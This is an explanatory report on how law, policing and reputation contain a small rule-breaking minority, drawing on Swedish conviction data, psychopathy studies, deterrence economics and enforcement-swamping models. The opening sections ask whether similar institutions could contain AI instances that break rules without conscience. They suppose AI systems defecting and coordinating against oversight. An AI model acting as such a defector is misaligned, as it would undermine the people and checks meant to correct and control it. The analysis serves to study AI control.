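# How Institutions Contain a Rule-Breaking Minority, and Whether They Could Contain AI Instances

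## What is the claim, and how small is the rule-breaking minority?

In every large society, some people break shared rules when it benefits them and feel little guilt afterwards. Psychologists study the extreme cases as psychopathy. Criminologists find in court records that a small group of repeat offenders commits a large part of serious crime. Some people without scruples gain powerful positions, but they seldom come to rule their societies. It is fair to ask why, since they have options that other people reject.

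The usual explanation for how institutions contain rule-breakers is that rule-breakers are few, each is weak alone, others often catch them, and they do not trust one another enough to work together. Law, policing, reputation and the division of power among offices all rely on these facts. None of these arrangements depends on reforming anyone, so a camera over the till that deters a thief has worked even if he still wants to steal.

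In this report, a *rule-breaker* is an agent that breaks shared rules when it gains by doing so and has no conscience to hold it back. Game theorists call such an agent a defector. The definition includes a tax cheat who would never hit anyone but excludes a man who kills in a rage and is horrified the next morning, even though he has done something far worse.

### The four preconditions

Rule-breakers are *rare* when there are few enough of them that enforcement does not run out of people and money. A shop with one guard can cope with a couple of thieves a day, but not with every tenth customer walking out without paying. Rarity in this sense depends on the number of rule-breakers relative to the capacity for enforcement. One percent of a country of ten million is 100,000 people, which is a small number only if there are enough police, judges and cells to deal with them.

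They are *individually weak* when none of them can single-handedly overpower or outlast the people who would act against him. A man who starts a bar fight may be stronger than anyone else there, but three other customers can still hold him down. People also sleep, fall ill, grow old and die, so opponents who cannot beat a tyrant this year can sometimes outlast him.

They are *detectable* when others notice breaches and trace them to the right agent often enough for a response to follow. A driver who comes back to a dented car has noticed a breach but doesn't know who did it.

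Rule-breakers are *uncoordinated* when they do not pool information, effort or protection. An employee who pads his expenses risks being caught as long as a colleague checks the receipts. Once the two of them split the money, the check is worthless, and it may be worse than having no check, since everyone else still relies on it.

Meeting one condition well can sometimes make up for falling short on another. For example, a town can cope with one very strong bully if everyone notices him early and nobody joins him.

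### The argument, and where AI comes in

Set out in steps, the claim goes roughly as follows:

1. A small share of people are rule-breakers, and many of them will stay that way.
2. Institutions keep the harm they do within limits, without changing their character.
3. The institutions manage this because rule-breakers are rare, individually weak, detectable and uncoordinated.
4. If some AI systems turn out to be rule-breakers as well, institutions of a similar kind can contain them, provided that the same four conditions hold.

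Steps 3 and 4 are the contentious steps. Step 3 may give the wrong reason why institutions work. They may work mainly because nearly everyone else is honest, in which case containment could fail even if all four conditions held. The proviso in step 4 can fail at any of four points.

The comparison with AI grew out of a dispute about what kind of mind training produces. In reinforcement learning, a system is rewarded for good outcomes and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Some researchers expect a powerful system trained this way to pursue its goals ruthlessly and treat rules as obstacles. Others reply that the human brain also learns from reward and punishment, yet most people end up caring about rules. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, sides with the pessimists but takes the human example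 seriously. He traces human decency to an innate reward for the approval of others, including imagined others, and guesses that something like 99 percent of people have an inner motive to follow norms. Psychopathy shows that this process sometimes fails, and human societies have had institutions to deal with those failures.

With AI, it also matters whether one is counting models or instances. A *model* is a trained AI system defined by one set of learned parameters, its weights. An *AI instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context; people tend to call it an agent when it acts through tools such as a web browser. Two people who open a chat with the same assistant at the same moment are using two instances of one model. Nothing in human life corresponds closely to this. "One percent are rule-breakers" might mean one model in a hundred or one instance in a hundred.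 Those are very different situations, because copies of a model share its weights and may share its bad tendencies.

### Violent convictions in Sweden

Researchers can measure the human minority unusually cleanly in Sweden, because every resident has a personal identity number that links court records to hospital and school records. *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) counted convictions for violent crime from 1973 to 2004 among all 2,393,765 people who were born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 and lived there at age 15. Violent crime here includes homicide, assault, robbery, kidnapping, arson and unlawful threats. Swedish law does not allow plea bargaining, so defendants cannot have a violent charge reduced to a non-violent one in exchange for a guilty plea.

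Only 3.9 percent of the cohort had any violent convictions. The team called anyone with three or more a persistent violent offender. These 24,342 people made up 1.0 percent of the cohort and accounted for 63.2 percent of all violent convictions.

| Violent convictions, 1973–2004 | People | Share of the cohort | Share of all violent convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300,123 | 96.1% | 0% |
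| 1 or 2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% |

Chance alone would produce some concentration, but far less than this. The cohort averaged about one violent conviction for every ten people. If everyone had run that same risk and each conviction had been independent, only about 350 people would have had three or more convictions, according to the Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events). The actual number was about seventy times higher.

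The risk of another violent conviction also rose with each one. Of the people with one violent conviction, 44 percent went on to a second. Of those with two, 59 percent went on to a third, and of those with three, 68 percent went on to a fourth. After eleven, about 90 percent were convicted again. This may be because each step filters out people who offended only once and leaves those with a lasting tendency. A record may also make the next conviction more likely, since the police already know the person and employers don't want to hire him. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and conviction counts alone can't separate them. Falk and colleagues calculate that if every violent career had stopped at the third conviction, 53 percent of the violent convictions would never have happened, and they take this as a case for spending heavily on a small group.

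The definition describes a rule-breaker who weighs gains against losses, but most of these offenders were not so calculating. Many in the Swedish register were young, male, and drunk or addicted for at least part of their criminal careers. About a third of the persistent group had at some point been hospitalized with a diagnosed drug or alcohol disorder, compared with 1.6 percent of the matched people without violent convictions. Containing such people is good evidence that institutions can deal with impulsive offenders, but weaker evidence that they can deal with patient ones.

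### How common is psychopathy?

Psychopathy is closer to the lack of conscience in the definition. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (2026) describes it as a disorder of personality that combines manipulation and callous disregard for other people with thrill-seeking, poor control of anger and persistent antisocial behaviour. The usual test is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A clinician interviews the person, reads the case files and scores twenty items, for a total between 0 and 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30.

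*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies that looked for psychopathy outside prisons and clinics, covering 16 samples and 11,497 people. The overall estimate was 4.5 percent, but estimates from individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent and depended heavily on how researchers measured psychopathy and whom they sampled.

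| Samples pooled | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or one of its versions | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Adults in the community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of companies and other organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

The gap between 1.2 and 5.4 percent may come from the people sampled as well as the instrument used, because all seven student samples used questionnaires rather than Hare's checklist. When Sanz-García and colleagues put both factors into one regression, the type of sample still made a clear difference and the type of instrument narrowly missed statistical significance. Sixteen samples are too few to settle how much each factor contributes.

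There may be no true figure for how many people are psychopaths. Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, gave a psychopathy questionnaire to 289 Americans recruited to mirror the adult population. The scores formed a bell curve, with no gap separating psychopaths from everyone else, so researchers have to choose a cutoff, and they choose different ones. *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009) reports a prevalence of 0.6 percent among British adults, using a cutoff of 13 on the checklist's short screening version. Forensic work usually treats a score of 13 on that scale as subclinical and sets the cutoff for the full label at 18.

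*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) shows the same thing with a different method. The study translated several rival theories of psychopathy into the terms of one personality test. Under most definitions, a person counted as a clinical case if they showed at least 75 percent of the defining traits to a marked degree, and as a subclinical case at 60 percent. About 0.55 percent of participants were clinical cases and about 1.65 percent were subclinical. The sample was 682 people, mostly relatives and friends of psychology students, so there were about four clinical cases and eleven subclinical ones.

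About one percent is therefore a reasonable working figure for severe cases in the general community, though the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. Its similarity to the Swedish one percent is a coincidence.

### How far the two groups overlap

Only about a tenth of the persistent violent offenders in Sweden had a hospital diagnosis of any personality disorder, let alone psychopathy. This is certainly an undercount, as Falk and colleagues acknowledge, because their registers contained only diagnoses made during hospital stays. Prison surveys do not have this limitation, and they also show that most male prisoners are not psychopaths. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review of the neurobiology of selfishness, puts criminal psychopaths at 16 percent of male prisoners in the United States and close to 8 percent in England and Wales. Those rates are many times higher than in the general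 population.

Not all psychopaths are criminals, either. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley insisted on this in the 1940s, when he defined psychopathy by shallow emotion, lack of remorse and an outward appearance of normality. Hare developed his checklist on prisoners, and some of its items cover juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's crimes. A callous person with no record therefore starts with a lower score than an equally callous person who has been to prison. This is one reason to be wary of treating the 1.2 percent as a count of people without a conscience, even though it comes from the most respected instrument.

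Where psychopathy and violence do overlap, the harm seems to be heavily concentrated. For *The impact of psychopathy on violence among the household population*, Coid and Yang (2011) asked 638 adults in England, Scotland and Wales about their own violence instead of relying on convictions. The 2.1 percent who scored 11 or more on the screening checklist accounted for 18.7 percent of the violent incidents. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* cites a stricter result from the same research, in which 0.7 percent of the population accounted for 17.5 percent of the incidents over five years. This group is a third the size of the first but has nearly the same share of the violence, which would mean that nearly all of the excess comes from the people with the highest scores. But 0.7 percent of 638 is four or five people, so one unusually violent respondent could change that result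 a lot, and the exact percentages are not very reliable.

### Who is missing from the count

Convictions undercount crime because someone has to notice the crime, identify the offender and prove it. *Scaling up from convictions to self-reported offending*, by Theobald, Farrington and colleagues, compares the thefts and violent offences that 506 Pittsburgh boys admitted in interviews with those in court records, from age 13 to 24. The boys admitted an average of 22 offences for every conviction, and a boy who admitted offending had a 54 percent chance of being convicted of something. The chance was higher for boys who offended often or seriously.

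So conviction records miss most offences but pick up a fair share of the worst offenders. This makes them a better guide to how rare rule-breakers are than the ratio of 22 to 1 suggests, because much of the hidden crime is committed by people whom the courts will convict of something else. It also means that the Swedish figures may exaggerate how concentrated violence is. If frequent offenders are easier to catch, or if the police watch men they already know more closely, convictions will be more concentrated than the crimes are. Falk and colleagues accept that their numbers leave out a "dark figure" of unrecorded crime, and they treat the official data as a crude guide to it.

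The Swedish study also left out sexual offences, anything done before age 15, and all first-generation immigrants, whose records were incomplete. It had no information on time served, so some people may have stopped at one or two convictions only because they were in prison. Falk and colleagues think their results apply to western Europe and Canada, and they suspect that the skew would be milder in a more violent society.

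The most important omission is people who have the traits but never go to court. According to *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, many people with psychopathic features seldom come into contact with the justice system, and some live for years within the bounds of conventional society while harming those around them. Some of them may work in companies, since the meta-analysis found a high rate among company staff, but the evidence is weak. That rate comes from only three samples totalling 668 people (American managers, Australian purchasing professionals and employees of an Australian advertising agency), and its confidence interval runs from 3 to 25 percent. Still, if unscrupulous people who are sober and patient tend to work in offices while the impulsive ones go to prison, then criminal records cover only the rule-breakers who were caught, and anyone who judges institutions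 by those records will overestimate how well they work.

We also can't assume that the 96.1 percent of Swedes with no violent conviction are all people of good conscience, because they all grew up with police, courts and prisons already in place. Some would never have hurt anyone, but others may have been deterred by the likely consequences, and conviction records don't distinguish between the two groups.

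## How do law and policing hold crime down with so few officers?

A rich country typically has only a few police officers for every thousand residents, and most of them are off duty at any given moment. If a tenth of the population went out stealing tonight, the police could do very little about it. They manage because most people don't try to steal. Some have no wish to, while others would like to but expect to be punished. The economics of crime is mostly about the second group.

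### Crime as a choice

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated lawbreaking as a choice a person makes if he expects to do better that way than by spending his time and money on something else. On this view, criminals may have the same motives as other people but more to gain from crime or less to lose.

In the simplest version, let *g* be the gain from an offence, *p* the chance of conviction and *f* the punishment, converted into money. A person who cares only about the average outcome offends when

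*g* > *p* × *f*

Someone thinking of stealing a $200 bicycle would be fined $1,000 if convicted. If the chance of conviction is 10 percent, his expected fine is $100, so stealing the bicycle is still worth it. If the chance rises to 30 percent, the expected fine is $300, and he leaves the bicycle alone.

Deterrence here depends only on the product of the chance of conviction, *p*, and the punishment, *f*, so a government could halve *p*, double *f* and deter just as many people. It would also save money, because it would need fewer police and judges. In the extreme case, it would catch almost nobody and punish the few it caught very severely. Becker noted that English-speaking countries leaned this way in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when convictions were unlikely and sentences were harsh.

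The two are no longer interchangeable once people have feelings about risk. Becker's full version uses utility (how much an outcome is worth to the person) instead of money. If *Y* is the offender's income from the offence and *U* his utility, then

expected utility = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

People who dislike risk are deterred more by a given percentage increase in punishment than by the same percentage increase in the chance of conviction, and the reverse is true of people who like risk. Many judges believed that the certainty of conviction mattered more than the severity of the sentence, and Becker pointed out that if they were right, offenders must on balance like risk.

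### Certainty does more than severity

The judges seem to have been right, at least about arrest. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from several reviews of the research that the certainty of arrest deters people, and that the severity of the punishment matters much less. The certainty of punishment depends on the chances of being arrested, charged, convicted and sentenced, but nearly all the good evidence concerns arrest. It doesn't show whether mandatory prison terms after an arrest deter anyone.

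On the threat of prison, Nagin finds five studies convincing.

| Change in the threat | Result |
|---|---|
| Swift and near-certain jail for people who ignore a court-ordered fine | Substantial increase in payment |
| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | Arrests about 20% lower among people with two such convictions |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
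| Move from juvenile to adult courts at age 18 in Florida | Very small fall in offending, not statistically significant |
| The same move in a national survey of young American men | Expected risk of jail for car theft up 5.2 percentage points, no convincing change in offending |

The California result is the best evidence in the table that a long sentence can deter crime. The researchers compared people who had two convictions for serious felonies with people who had been tried for a second serious felony but convicted of a lesser offense. The groups were similar in age, race and time served, but only the first was one conviction away from a very long sentence. Even so, keeping someone in prison for 25 years probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

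A larger estimate comes from Italy, which in 2006 released many prisoners early on the condition that anyone who reoffended would serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. According to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation that reviewed the research on sentencing, each 10 percent increase in the prospective sentence was associated with 7.4 percent fewer convictions. But the prisoners with the least time left to serve had also spent longer in Italy's overcrowded prisons, so they may have reoffended because prison had made them more inclined to commit crimes, rather than because they had less to fear.

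In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or better lawful jobs, and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences. In a separate study of American cities from 1960 to 2010, they weighted each crime by its cost to society and estimated an elasticity of crime with respect to police numbers of about −0.5. This means a city that hired 10 percent more police would reduce the cost of crime by about 5 percent, with a larger effect on violence than on theft. Other estimates range from about −0.1 to −1, depending on the study and the crime. Durlauf and Nagin suggest moving money from prisons to policing for similar reasons, though they call their conclusions tentative.

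A taste for risk is only one possible explanation of why certainty matters more than severity. Nagin points to the harm done by the arrest itself, such as losing a job or the respect of one's family, which may be greater than the official penalty and hardly depends on its length. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, argues that many offenders are impulsive and give little weight to the distant future. Adding a second decade to a ten-year sentence hardly deters such people, but the prospect of a night in jail tomorrow can.

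Offenders can also respond only to the risk they think they face. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, says deterrence depends on people's own estimates of whether they will get caught, which they revise when they are punished. A city could double its detectives and deter no burglars if none of them noticed the change. Tyler also doubts that threats are the best tool, because he thinks other ways of getting people to follow rules can be at least as powerful and cost less.

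This helps explain how a small police force can have a large effect. Nagin thinks most of the deterrence comes from officers whose presence stops a crime from happening, whom he calls sentinels, rather than from officers who catch people afterwards. Studies of faster responses to emergency calls found no improvement in arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the offender has left. An officer already standing outside a shop can deter a crime there without relying on a prompt call.

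Police can also reduce crime by concentrating patrols where it is most common. In Minneapolis, 3 percent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. When researchers randomly chose some of these "hot spots" and roughly doubled the patrols, total crime calls fell by 6 to 13 percent. Nagin reports that seven of nine such evaluations found significant reductions. Crime didn't simply move to neighbouring streets, and in some studies it fell there too.

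### Incapacitation

Prison can prevent crime even if nobody is afraid of it, because a man in a cell can't break into a house. Criminologists call this *incapacitation*, and it matters a great deal for people like Sweden's persistent violent offenders, who were often in no state to weigh their chances of being caught or the sentence they would face.

When a state locks up more people and crime falls, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from incapacitation, which leaves fewer criminals on the street, and how much from deterrence, which makes the remaining ones more afraid. Nagin faults much of the older research for mixing up the two. The California study avoids the problem because everyone in it was free to offend.

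Incapacitation mostly stops preventing crime once prisoners are released. Nagin and his co-authors found that, compared with punishments such as probation, prison either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it. Long sentences also keep people locked up past the age at which they are most dangerous. Among released American prisoners, those aged 40 or over were rearrested for violent crime within three years at a rate 56 percent lower than those aged 24 or under.

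Deterrence also gets cheaper as it succeeds, because nobody has to carry out a threat that everyone believes. Incapacitation, by contrast, requires a cell for every offender for as long as he remains dangerous. Kleiman notes that American prisons and jails held about 300,000 people in the mid-1970s and more than two million by 2005, and he thought the fall in crime was small for such an increase. A country can lock up one percent of its population at great expense, but no country could lock up twenty percent.

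### Enforcement swamping

Deterrence also depends on how many people offend, because police, courts and prisons can deal with only so many offences at once. If offences increase and this capacity doesn't, each offender's chance of punishment falls, which makes offending more attractive to everyone else. Kleiman calls this *enforcement swamping*. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, showed that it can lead a community to either of two stable levels of crime, one high and one low, under the same laws.

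Suppose a town has 1,000 people, each of whom can commit one offence per period. An offence brings the offender a gain of 1, and punishment brings a loss of 4. The authorities can punish at most 50 offences per period, and when there are more than 50, they choose whom to punish at random. Twenty people offend whatever the risk. The other 980 have no scruples about offending, but they weigh the risk of punishment.

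If only the 20 habitual offenders break the law, the authorities punish all of them and could punish 30 more. Anyone else who joined in would gain 1 and certainly lose 4, so the other 980 people comply.

Now suppose all 1,000 offend. The authorities still punish 50, so each person's chance of punishment is 5 percent and the expected penalty is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Offending brings a gain of 1, so anyone who complied would give up a net gain of 0.8. The town therefore stays lawless, even though the people and the law are the same as before.

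Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The tipping point between them is where the expected cost equals the gain. If *N* people offend, and *N* is more than 50, the chance of punishment is 50/*N*, so the tipping point is where

(50/*N*) × 4 = 1, which gives *N* = 200

When there are fewer than 200 offenders, the expected punishment outweighs the gain from crime, so people stop offending until only the habitual offenders are left. Above 200, the gain is greater than the expected punishment, and people join in until everyone is offending. In general, the tipping point is capacity times sanction, divided by the gain.

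| Capacity | Sanction | Tipping point | Expected cost if all 1,000 offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 200 offenders | 0.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 offenders | 0.4 |
| 50 | 8 | 400 offenders | 0.4 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 offenders | 0.8 |

Doubling either capacity or severity moves the tipping point to 400. A town that has drifted up to 300 offenders would go on to total lawlessness without either change but would recover with one. In a town with 1,000 offenders, even both changes together are not enough, because the expected cost is still below 1. The authorities would have to raise capacity or severity to more than five times its original level to make crime unprofitable there.

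Doubling capacity raises the tipping point as much as doubling severity, but in practice adding capacity usually works better because people respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, as the evidence above shows. Harsher sanctions can also reduce capacity. If the sanction is prison and the number of cells is fixed, doubling sentences halves the rate at which prisons can admit people. The sanction rises to 8, capacity falls to 25, and the tipping point stays at 200.

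The example shows how rare rule-breakers must be. With 100 habitual offenders, half would escape punishment in any period, but the expected penalty would still be 2 and everyone else would still comply. With 250, the expected penalty would fall to 0.8, and the other 750 people would have reason to break the rules too, even if they had all complied until then. So the number of committed offenders has to stay below about 200, and that limit depends on police capacity. If half the police left, it would fall to 100.

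The lawless town also punishes more people than the orderly one, 50 per period against 20. Kleiman and Kilmer emphasise this because punishment is painful and expensive. A large enough increase in the chance of punishment can reduce both crime and the amount of punishment imposed.

*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) also finds several possible equilibria, in a model where authorities choose their resources in advance and can't expand them when crime rises. Real towns would tip less neatly than the example because people differ in what they gain from crime, they notice changes in the odds slowly, and many have scruples.

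### Escaping the bad equilibrium

A lawless town can recover without hiring more officers if its authorities stop treating all offenders alike. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) explains this with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one violation per round. If both break the rule, each has a one-in-two chance of being punished. The expected cost of breaking it is therefore $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it.

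Now the enforcer announces that if both break the rule, Al will pay. Al obeys, since $10 is less than the $15 he would be certain to pay. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to pay, so he obeys too. The enforcer prevents both violations without punishing anyone or adding capacity.

The authorities in the town of 1,000 could do the same by publishing an alphabetical list of names and promising to punish offenders in that order. The first 50 people on the list are certain to be punished if they offend, so those who care about the odds comply. This leaves capacity to punish people further down the list, who now face the same threat, and so on. Kleiman calls this "dynamic concentration". In practice, the police would be more likely to concentrate on a street, a gang or a type of crime than on an alphabetical list.

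For this to work, people have to know where they are on the list, believe the threat and care about it. If the first 50 people on the list were all habitual offenders, they would use up all the enforcement capacity and the threat would never reach anyone else. Kleiman warns against bluffing, because an agency that fails to carry out one threat will find it harder to make people believe the next.

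Acting early also helps. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, find that the same enforcement resources have more impact when an illegal market is still small than after it has grown. In the town, stopping the 201st offender takes much less effort than getting 1,000 offenders to obey the law again.

A town that has recovered stays safe only while people decide separately whether to offend. With 20 habitual offenders, about 180 more people would have to start offending at the same time to push the town over its tipping point. None of them would want to go first, but all of them would profit if they could agree on a day. Kleiman describes this problem in a car park where one attendant can ticket 100 cars a day. The car park stays orderly unless all 1,000 commuters agree to park illegally on the same morning. He didn't think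 this was likely, because offenders who gather in one place usually do so without any explicit agreement. A riot is an exception, because the crowd protects each looter. Groups that overpower the police are a different problem.

### What happens when the police disappear

A few cities have lost their police, which provides evidence that researchers could not get by experiment. In September 1944, German forces occupying Denmark arrested the country's police. Nagin reports that crime rose immediately, with street crimes such as robbery increasing sharply and fraud changing much less. This makes sense if police presence is what deters crime, because patrols can deter robbery but do little to prevent fraud.

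The figures come from the Norwegian criminologist Johannes Andenaes, whose account Nagin follows. Copenhagen had about ten robberies a month in 1943 and more than a hundred soon after the arrests. Courts gave convicted robbers heavier sentences, but this didn't make up for the missing police. Denmark was also in its fifth year of occupation, with shortages and a black market. Robberies had already risen from about ten a year in 1939 to about ten a month in 1943, while the police were still at work, so the war alone had caused a large increase.

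Montreal's police went on strike for about sixteen hours in October 1969. Robbers held up at least six banks, looters broke into about a hundred shops, and two men were shot dead. The firefighters were also on strike. Some of the worst violence came from a long-running dispute in which taxi drivers attacked the garage of a company with special rights to pick up passengers at the airport. At least that part of the disorder was a protest rather than opportunistic theft.

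The deadliest case is the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. In February 2017, relatives of police officers blocked the gates of their barracks in a dispute over pay, and patrols stopped. The police union counted more than 140 killings in roughly ten days. The state normally had three or four a day. Many of the dead were reportedly killed in fighting between gangs. Schools and shops closed and buses stopped running, which kept potential victims at home and may have prevented more deaths. The federal government sent in soldiers within days, so the state was never entirely without enforcement.

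Smaller losses of policing have similar effects. After a police shooting and riots in Cincinnati in 2001, officers made fewer arrests for minor crimes, and crime increased substantially. Police numbers can also rise for reasons unrelated to crime. When the terrorism alert level rose in Washington, D.C., police presence around the National Mall reportedly went up by half, and crime there fell. Nagin finds changes like these more convincing than comparisons between cities, because cities with a lot of crime tend to hire more police.

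Police clearly reduce crime, but none of these cases shows that a community can *tip*. If enforcement swamping had taken hold, crime should have stayed high after the old force returned at its old strength. Montreal and Espírito Santo both brought in soldiers, the kind of temporary reinforcement that would tip a community back. Denmark's police returned when the occupation ended, but almost everything else changed at the same time.

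The cases also suggest that many people obey the law for reasons other than fear of punishment, which the example of the town of 1,000 leaves out. With no police, that town's tipping point is zero and everybody offends. Yet the great majority of Montreal's more than one million inhabitants robbed no one that day. Some probably expected the police to return and investigate, but that is unlikely to have been their only reason. The arithmetic of swamping applies to people restrained only by the threat of punishment, who seem to be a fairly small part of most populations.

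### HOPE and its replication

Kleiman thought a probation programme in Hawaii had put the theory into practice. Probation lets a convicted person stay out of prison as long as he follows rules such as staying off drugs. Before the programme, probation officers in Honolulu had too many cases to react to every failed drug test, so punishment was neither swift nor certain. They often let violations pile up until a judge sent the person to prison for years.

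HOPE, which began in 2004, reversed this. A judge warned probationers in open court that every violation would send them to jail immediately, usually for only a few days. They then had to take frequent random drug tests. Angela Hawken and Kleiman evaluated the programme in a randomised trial with about 500 probationers. After a year, police had arrested 21 percent of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation. Many other American courts copied the idea.

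The federal government then paid for a larger trial with about 1,500 probationers in four counties, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016 that the courts had mostly run the programme as intended, but that new arrests did not differ significantly overall between HOPE and ordinary probation.

It isn't clear why the results were so different. Ordinary probation may have been worse in Honolulu than in the four counties, which would have made HOPE look better by comparison. The original judge may also have been unusually good at persuading probationers that he wanted them to succeed. If the programme needs such a judge, certainty and speed alone don't explain its success. The larger trial covered four places instead of one, so it deserves more weight.

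Neither trial tested enforcement swamping itself, because both randomised individuals, and swamping is about how one person's odds of punishment depend on what everyone else does. Testing it would require randomising whole courts or neighbourhoods. But the replication does count against an assumption behind Kleiman's practical proposals, that people with criminal records and drug problems will mostly comply once punishment is quick and nearly certain. In his other example, police in High Point, North Carolina, cracked down on open drug dealing with direct warnings and few arrests. There too, the effects first reported were very large, but a later assessment, which Nagin agrees with, found them far more modest.

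Probationers who keep failing drug tests, even though they know they will be jailed, are like the town's 20 habitual offenders. The threat doesn't stop them, so each violation takes court time and a jail bed. Frequent testing also uncovers violations that an overworked probation officer would have missed. A court that promises to punish every violation can therefore end up with more cases than it can handle, unless most of the people it threatens change their behaviour.

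## How does reputation stop cheats where there are no police?

Fear of losing a job, customers or friends after an arrest partly deters people from crime. Employers and neighbours can impose the same losses without a court, even for things that would never reach one, such as a plumber's shoddy work or a cousin's unpaid loans. Where the police are absent or too far away, fear of these losses may be the main thing that stops people from cheating.

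A cheat can lose the business of his victim (direct reciprocity, in game theory) and of other people who hear what he did (indirect reciprocity).

### Losing the victim's business

Suppose two farmers can help each other with the harvest. A farmer who helps loses *c*, and his neighbour gains a larger amount, *b*. If both help, each gains *b* − *c* overall. But each would do better by accepting help and staying at home when his own turn comes. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each person does better by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both would gain if neither cheated. If there is only one harvest, a selfish farmer stays at home.

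Repetition can change his mind. Let *w* be the chance, after each harvest, that the two will deal with each other again, so that they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) harvests in all. One farmer plays tit-for-tat, which means that he helps the first time and then copies whatever his neighbour did last. A neighbour who always helps him gains *b* − *c* every time. A neighbour who never helps gains *b* once and nothing after that. Helping is therefore the better choice when

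(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other person 5, a neighbour does better by helping than by cheating only when the chance of meeting again is more than 20 percent. At 50 percent, a helpful neighbour can expect a total of 8 points, compared with 5 for a cheat. At 10 percent, he can expect only about 4.4, so he would do better to cheat.

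Tit-for-tat won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, but it copes badly with accidents. If a farmer misses his neighbour's harvest because his cart broke down, the neighbour retaliates, the farmer retaliates for that, and the feud can go on for years. More forgiving strategies avoid this by sometimes helping a neighbour who has just failed to help.

### Losing everyone else's business

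In a city, people often deal with strangers they will never meet again. The theorists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found a condition under which reputation can keep them honest. Suppose people meet in random pairs, and an honest person helps his partner unless he knows the partner to be a cheat. Let *q* be the chance that he knows his partner's record. If nearly everyone is honest, an honest person gains *b* − *c* from each meeting. A cheat pays nothing and gains *b* whenever his partner hasn't heard of him, for an average of *b*(1 − *q*). Honesty pays when

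*b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, a cheat does worse than he would by being honest if more than one in five of his partners know his record. This can happen even if he fools most of the people he meets.

This threshold assumes that cheats are rare. As cheats become more common, honest people waste more help on those they don't recognise. Above a certain share of cheats, which can be calculated from the same payoffs, cheating becomes the better choice.

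| Chance of knowing a partner's record | Honest person's gain among honest people | Cheat's gain among honest people | Share of cheats above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 4.5 | Cheating always pays |
| 1 in 5 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 3.75 | 25% |
| 1 in 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 75% |

So reputation can reach a tipping point much as policing can, except that the shortage is of information instead of officers. The less people in a community know about one another, the fewer cheats it can tolerate.

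The model makes gossip more reliable than it is in life. In the model, every record is accurate, and onlookers can tell someone who refuses to help a known cheat from someone who is a cheat himself.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case is that of the Maghribi traders, which the economic historian Avner Greif studied in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989). They were eleventh-century Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean and relied on agents overseas. Many of their letters survived in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, where people deposited old papers that might contain the name of God. A merchant in Egypt might send pepper to an agent in Sicily whom he had no way of watching, and who could steal it, lie about the price or make no effort to sell it well.

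Greif argues that the traders dealt with this by forming a "coalition". They mostly hired one another, passed on news about one another's conduct and shunned agents they believed had cheated. The clearest example in *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) is Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, whom other traders suspected of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money. In a letter to one former associate, Abūn said the man was ashamed to hear from him, and he complained elsewhere that nobody would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, found that Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success in keeping or widening his circle of associates, which suggests that a boycott can keep hurting someone after he is cleared.

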